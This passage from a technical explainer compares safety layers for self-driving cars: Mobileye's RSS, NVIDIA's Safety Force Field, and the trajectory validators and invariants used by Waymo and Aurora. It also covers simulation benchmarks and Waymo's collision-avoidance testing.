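where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Developers could then test each system separately on about 100,000 hours of data.

Unlike Zoox's pair of systems, a majority vote reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers. But the error rate depends heavily on c. If bad weather makes two systems fail together 100 times as often as chance would suggest, the error rate is 60 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because, for example, fog makes cameras miss objects but makes lidar detect objects that aren't there. Their argument is plausible for some failures, but it isn't based on measurements.

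### Blame and avoidance

RSS also assigns responsibility for a crash to anyone involved who did not respond properly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this can blame a driver for breaking the rules even if doing so helped someone else. Suppose b_max is 8 m/s², and a car brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child and is hit from behind. RSS would hold the braking car responsible because it braked harder than RSS allows.

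The opposite problem is probably more common. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason stays within the limit, so RSS puts the duty to avoid a collision on whoever is behind. Such braking can still contribute to a crash, as it did with Zoox's vehicles. A company that used RSS only to show that its cars were not to blame could overlook the harm they cause.

The fifth rule does require a car to avoid crashes that someone else is causing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also recognize that braking hard for a false alarm is dangerous when someone is behind. But their solution is to make such sensing errors rare, and the proper response itself does not account for the driver behind.

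### Dense traffic

A long following distance takes up road space and invites other drivers to cut in. If cars are 4.5 m long and keep the 25.7 m gap at 15 m/s, a lane carries about 1,800 cars an hour. If the rear car's guaranteed braking rises from 4 m/s² to 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks and the lane carries about 2,800.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined more than 14 million data points from Waymo's recordings and found that only a little over half of drivers strictly kept a safety-distance rule. Serious violations were fairly rare, though, so a self-driving car would not need to drive very differently from most people.

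Cars that communicate could follow more closely, though this helps little while most cars cannot send such messages. *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) calculates that with a communication delay of 0.1 s, one small car could follow 0.45 s behind another. In comparisons involving vehicles of different sizes, its model gave shorter following distances than RSS, especially above 30 km/h.

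Mobileye's own answer is *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends the safe-distance definition to other braking profiles (schedules for how a car slows down). Mobileye can also point out that a guarantee calls for a cautious formula. *ScenePilot* (2026) likewise calls RSS's distances intentionally conservative, and it uses a less cautious version to find difficult test scenarios that a car could physically survive.

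A car that rejects every unsafe plan may also get stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) added a different rule-based check to existing driving networks, along with software that proposes alternatives when the check rejects a plan. In simulation, this almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, but in some cases the car avoided a crash and then stayed stopped because the software found no acceptable way to continue.

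### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chip company NVIDIA has a similar system. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car is usually to brake firmly while holding its course. A car's claimed set is the space and time it might occupy during that procedure. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, each car must reduce the overlap at least as well as its safety procedure would. The software rules out combinations of steering and braking that would do worse. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* accuses NVIDIA of imitating RSS, but the two systems differ in ways that matter for a planner's bounds.

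The Safety Force Field treats steering and braking together. Under RSS, a situation is safe if either the distance along the road or the sideways distance is large enough. Nistér and colleagues point out that a car edging diagonally into a packed lane may have neither distance, even though the manoeuvre is safe at walking pace. A system that checks the two distances separately would block the manoeuvre, and the car might never get into the lane.

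NVIDIA also keeps traffic rules out of collision avoidance. A separate layer decides who should yield, so a mistake about a traffic light or a solid line cannot switch off collision avoidance. If a pedestrian steps out so late that a collision is inevitable, the car must brake regardless of who had priority, which closes the gap in RSS's definitions.

RSS and the Safety Force Field also treat swerving differently. RSS requires a legal evasive manoeuvre if one exists. The Safety Force Field allows but does not require a swerve that does better than the safety procedure, and Nistér and colleagues warn that relying on other evasive manoeuvres could endanger more road users. In the example of the pedestrian at 15 m, the car could satisfy the Safety Force Field by braking in its lane and still hit the pedestrian. To avoid the collision, the motion planner would have to find the swerve and have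 permission to cross the line.

RSS's formula includes reaction time, while the Safety Force Field's basic theory leaves it out. NVIDIA says that in a real car the safety procedure includes margins for reaction time and other delays.

### A slow model that gives advice

Mobileye has since added a slower system above its planner. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a vision-language-semantic-action (VLSA) model that interprets complicated scenes. Mobileye compares it to an adult sitting beside a young driver. VLSA gives the planner structured guidance but does not output trajectories or control the car. A fast system makes the reflexive decisions and handles safety-critical control under formal safety layers. Waymo likewise combines a slow model with a separate validation layer.

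Mobileye says only that the fast system runs at a high rate and the slow one at a low rate. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports from the company's earnings call that the fast system runs dozens of times per second. He gives the example of a police officer who blocks a lane and signals cars to wait or change course. The fast system keeps the car from hitting the officer. The slow system recognizes the signal as an instruction and can then make the planner drive more cautiously, not overtake, or give way.

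This division makes sense because a slow model could not react in time to a pedestrian 15 m ahead. It also limits the harm from a mistaken interpretation, because the planner's response still has to pass the safety layer.

But Mobileye's claim that the slow system's decisions "don't affect safety" is too strong. Suppose the officer is keeping cars away from a flooded road. If the slow system misreads the officer's signal, the car could keep a safe distance from all other road users and still drive into the water.

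RSS's parameters raise a similar difficulty. Yang, Li and colleagues used a vision-language model to recognize snow and adjust the safety limits every 2 s, while the controller ran at 20 Hz. This worked well in their simulator, where the model had been trained on images of the same kind. But if the model misclassified snow as dry road, the controller would assume almost 8 m/s² of braking when only about 2 m/s² was available. Keeping the vision-language model out of safety decisions avoids that risk, but the controller then needs another way to detect a slippery road before it has to brake.

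## Waymo and Aurora: learned planners and the checks on them

Mobileye's slow model advises its planner, and a formula limits the resulting commands. Waymo and Aurora also put explicit checks on their software's driving, but they use neural networks for much of the planning. Neither company describes a behavioural planner that sets bounds for a motion planner. Their limits apply to whole trajectories instead, so the conflict between avoiding a collision and respecting a limit arises when a trajectory is checked.

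### Waymo: advice first, limits last

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes a model with three main parts:

- A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs a list of objects along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry information without fixed labels.
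- A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images.
- A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. The fast encoder detects room to pass, while the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, posted in August 2026, calls such signals "hints" and says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control.

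Unlike a behavioural planner, Waymo's slow model only gives the decoder hints. If the model takes a second to interpret a scene, the decoder can produce new trajectories in the meantime, and an outdated hint does not prevent it from planning a swerve. The drawback is that the decoder might also give a good hint too little weight and plan a path past the burning vehicle.

After the model generates trajectories, a separate AI-based layer on the car checks each one against binding physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as a "hard backstop" for trajectories that break a limit or risk a collision. The model outputs explicit objects and road features as well as embeddings partly because the layer needs to know, for example, where a pedestrian is to measure how close a trajectory comes to the pedestrian.

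In the example of the pedestrian at 15 m, suppose the lane line is a solid centre line, which the car is not supposed to cross. Taken literally, Waymo's description means that the validator rejects both staying in the lane and swerving over the line. Avoiding the collision presumably takes priority over obeying the traffic law, but Waymo has not published how it ranks the two, or what the car does if the validator rejects every trajectory.

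The validator may also not be fully independent of the planner, because the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the validator might too. By contrast, Zoox's second system has its own perception software.

### Aurora: propose, then rank

Chris Urmson, who led the technical work on Boss, later co-founded Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) argues that written rules cannot settle questions such as whether to take a small gap in the next lane, because the answer depends on whether another driver is slowing down to make room, how soon the exit comes, and much else. Aurora therefore trains its planner to learn such judgements from expert drivers, and writes rules only where the traffic code is clear, as with stopping at a red light.

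In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) describes a proposer that generates a broad set of trajectories that the truck could physically drive, and a ranker that scores them. The truck starts to follow the highest-scoring one, and the process repeats many times per second. The planner therefore chooses the manoeuvre and the path together, as in the design planned for Autoware 2.0.

The ranker learns its scores, or rewards, from recorded driving. Under the model that Bagnell cites, the probability that an expert would choose trajectory τ is

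P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Σ e^R(τ′)

where R is the reward and the sum covers all the candidates. Suppose another driver cuts in and the truck can ease off, change lane or brake hard, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the expert in the recording changed lane, training raises the reward for changing lane in scenes like this one and lowers the others.

Some requirements, which Aurora calls invariants, do not depend on the learned rewards and must hold throughout the drive. For instance, the truck must not leave the roadway or avoid one collision by causing another. If there is a car alongside, the ranker cannot choose the lane change, however high its reward. Bagnell argues that such rules matter most in rare situations, like meeting a wrong-way driver on a motorway, where there are few expert recordings to learn from and the experts may have made mistakes.

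None of Aurora's published examples forbids crossing a painted lane line, so a truck could swerve 0.4 m over one to avoid a pedestrian if the space beyond the line was clear.

### When every candidate breaks a rule

Suppose a wrong-way car is coming towards the truck, with traffic in the next lane and a ditch beside the road. If the truck stays in its lane, it will hit the car head-on. Changing lanes would cause a collision with the other traffic, and steering into the ditch would take the truck off the roadway.

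Bagnell writes that the software maintains invariants "inductively", meaning that if an invariant holds now, the truck acts so that it still holds at the next step. This works well for staying on the roadway, because the truck can nearly always brake in its lane. It works less well for avoiding collisions, which also depend on other people. Pek and Althoff's proof has the same limit. Aurora has not published what its ranker does when no candidate satisfies every invariant. It could use a fallback manoeuvre, or choose the candidate with the least serious violation, as a rulebook does.

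Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have published a complete answer for a similar design. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combine a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with FlowDrive*, a neural network whose output passes through some rules. A shared verifier rejects any trajectory that it expects to cause an at-fault collision within 2 s. The software scores those that remain:

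S = S_coll × S_driv × S_dir × G × P

S_coll falls if the car would overlap another object later in the plan. S_driv is the share of the car's positions that are inside the drivable area, and S_dir falls if the car drives too far against traffic. G penalizes standing still, and P averages progress, comfort and time to collision.

The verifier therefore treats near-term collisions as a hard constraint and the road edge as a soft one. If the trajectory that stays in lane fails the collision check, the car can swerve instead, because a trajectory with a tenth of its positions outside the drivable area loses only 10% of its score.

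If both planners' trajectories fail the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². This emergency stop does not have to pass the check, so it is always available. From 15 m/s, it would stop the car in about 14 m, just short of the pedestrian at 15 m, if the brakes responded instantly. But an unchecked stop could leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic, as happened to Cruise.

Le Large and colleagues tested the system in 1,118 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. The car caused 40 collisions without the verifier and 16 with it, and the researchers judged that no planner could have avoided ten of those 16. Each planner alone did about as well with the same verifier, causing 15 and 17 collisions, so the improvement came from the verifier and the harder emergency braking rather than from having two planners.

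PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. If those failures were independent, both planners would have failed together in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. They failed together in 197, roughly 70 times as many. A second planner helps in many situations, but each planner is much more likely to fail in scenes where the other fails.

### The case for end-to-end learning

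Tesla and Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, favour a single network that runs from the sensors to the driving output. They first argue that when the system is split into modules, each module passes on only the information that engineers selected, and small perception errors grow through prediction and planning. For example, a tracker might report a pedestrian as a box with a position and a speed but leave out that she is looking at her phone, and the planner cannot recover that detail. *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025) makes the same argument for Motional, the successor to nuTonomy.

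The other part of the case concerns training. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". In Tesla's network, he wrote, gradients flow all the way from the controls back to the sensor inputs, Teslarati reported. A gradient tells the training software how to change the network to improve the result:

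∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂τ · ∂τ/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

Here θ stands for the settings of the perception network, z for the information it passes on, τ for the trajectory and L for how bad the driving is. A hand-written rule, such as stopping if a pedestrian is within 2 m of the lane, can break this chain. Moving the pedestrian from 1.5 m to 1.4 m away doesn't change the trajectory, so ∂τ/∂z is zero and the perception network learns nothing from the driving. Developers then have to train it on a substitute such as average position error, which gives a 30 cm error for someone behind the car the same weight as a 30 cm error for someone about to step in front of it.

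Supporters also argue that good driving is hard to write down. Tesla used to prefer modular software because it was easier to debug, but Elluswamy said that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Wayve also says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that it can spread the cost of one large model over many customers' applications.

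This is a strong case for training the parts of a system together, but Waymo already does that. Its components exchange learned embeddings, and gradients pass through the whole model during training. The remaining dispute is mainly whether a separate check should be able to stop the car from following the network's trajectory.

Waymo and Aurora both say that a learned planner needs checks. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo gave no figures for this, and Axios points out that strict safety standards would favour the company with the longest record. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, makes an argument that is easier to assess. People often roll through stop signs, he says, so a network that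 imitates them will too, and engineers then have to patch its output for each new bad habit. If the rule is an invariant, which the truck must always obey, they state it once and can test for compliance.

But an invariant needs the kind of interface that Elluswamy objects to. Bagnell notes that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the software has a meaningful representation of the roadway. If the software puts the road edge in the wrong place, the check may reject a safe swerve or allow a dangerous one. Waymo's compromise is sensible, because the planner can use everything in the embeddings while the check uses the explicit objects, but the check still depends on the quality of those objects.

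### Rules against learning in simulation

In nuPlan, the planner drives one car for about 15 s and receives perfect information about its surroundings. The score, out of 100, measures progress, comfort and safety, and drops to zero for serious failures such as causing a collision. In the standard version with reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow a simple rule to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead.

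Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the most relevant of those vehicles with ones controlled by a neural network, which can also move sideways and give way. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, added 16 textbook planners to the comparison. The table combines some of their results with those of Le Large and colleagues:

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios | Hard scenarios, learned traffic |
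|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Look's best textbook planner | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from recordings | 82.4 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, plus rules | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned in self-play | 93.8 | – | – |

In simple traffic, the rule-based planners beat the one that only imitated recordings, and adding rules to the imitation planner raised its score by more than ten points. *RAD-LAD* (2026) also finds that many learned planners struggle to match PDM-Closed's reliability. But GIGAFLOW, which learned without recordings by driving among copies of itself, outscored PDM-Closed, so the weakness may come from imitation rather than from learning itself.

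The learned traffic reversed the planners' ranking in the hard scenarios. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from unrealistically simple traffic. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new traffic may also favour planners that imitate recorded drivers. Replaying the recorded driver in the hard scenarios scored 68.8 with the old traffic and 85.9 with the new. In a random selection of scenarios with learned traffic, PDM-Closed still scored higher than the Diffusion Planner, 90.6 to 88.5.

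Look also tested planners with imperfect perception. He kept the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, and replaced only its planner. In 436 photorealistic simulated scenarios, nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. The best planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's did so in 31. It did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn.

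UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so better planning alone could have prevented those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test could not separate perception errors from planning errors.

This is evidence against the idea that hand-made interfaces always make driving worse, because the textbook planners relied on explicit objects and road outlines. But it covers only one end-to-end model, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator did not penalize driving in the oncoming lane, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a planner crosses a line only when it should.

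### Waymo's emergency tests

Waymo tests its complete system on emergencies that other road users cause. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares the system with NIEON, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. NIEON reacts faster when a hazard develops suddenly than when it develops gradually. For each scenario, Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. This is a demanding standard, because a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

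Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo simulated more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. In one, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, its software had to do at least as well as NIEON, a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver, on the number of both collisions and likely serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed but do not give the scores.

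Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft dummies, to confirm that the simulator does not underestimate collisions. To check the coverage of its scenario library, it reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over. The library lacked 106 of them, and Waymo added more scenarios.

The tests leave out an important risk of overrides. They do not count a collision if the car swerves into the next lane or stops and is then hit by a vehicle that was not part of the original conflict. The collision count also excludes impacts while the car is stationary, so it would have left out Cruise's crash with the Prius. The separate injury count does not exclude such impacts.

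Emergency responses can be hard to judge. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, an older software release braked lightly and passed close by, while a newer one braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it because the software still met the standard.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe a much smaller test in more detail. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to respond. The software prevented 12 of 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 10 collisions and 84% for NIEON. A difference of two collisions is small, and the software was probably old, because Kusano and colleagues had already quoted the 84% figure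 in 2022.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a new reference model, ReD, which it developed with TU Delft. ReD updates its estimates of what other road users will do and chooses its own evasive manoeuvre, so it does not need to be given the best of three outcomes. It can also slow down before a conflict begins.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo has a good safety record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. This counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles.

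These figures cannot isolate the effect of the architecture, because they also reflect Waymo's sensors, its detailed maps and the places where it operates. In the IIHS study, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's software has also changed over the years, from many specialized models to a few large ones.

To measure what the validator contributes, Waymo would have to run the same software with and without it, which it could safely do only in simulation. Comparing companies would not measure this, even if the data existed. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate equivalent rates for its competitors.
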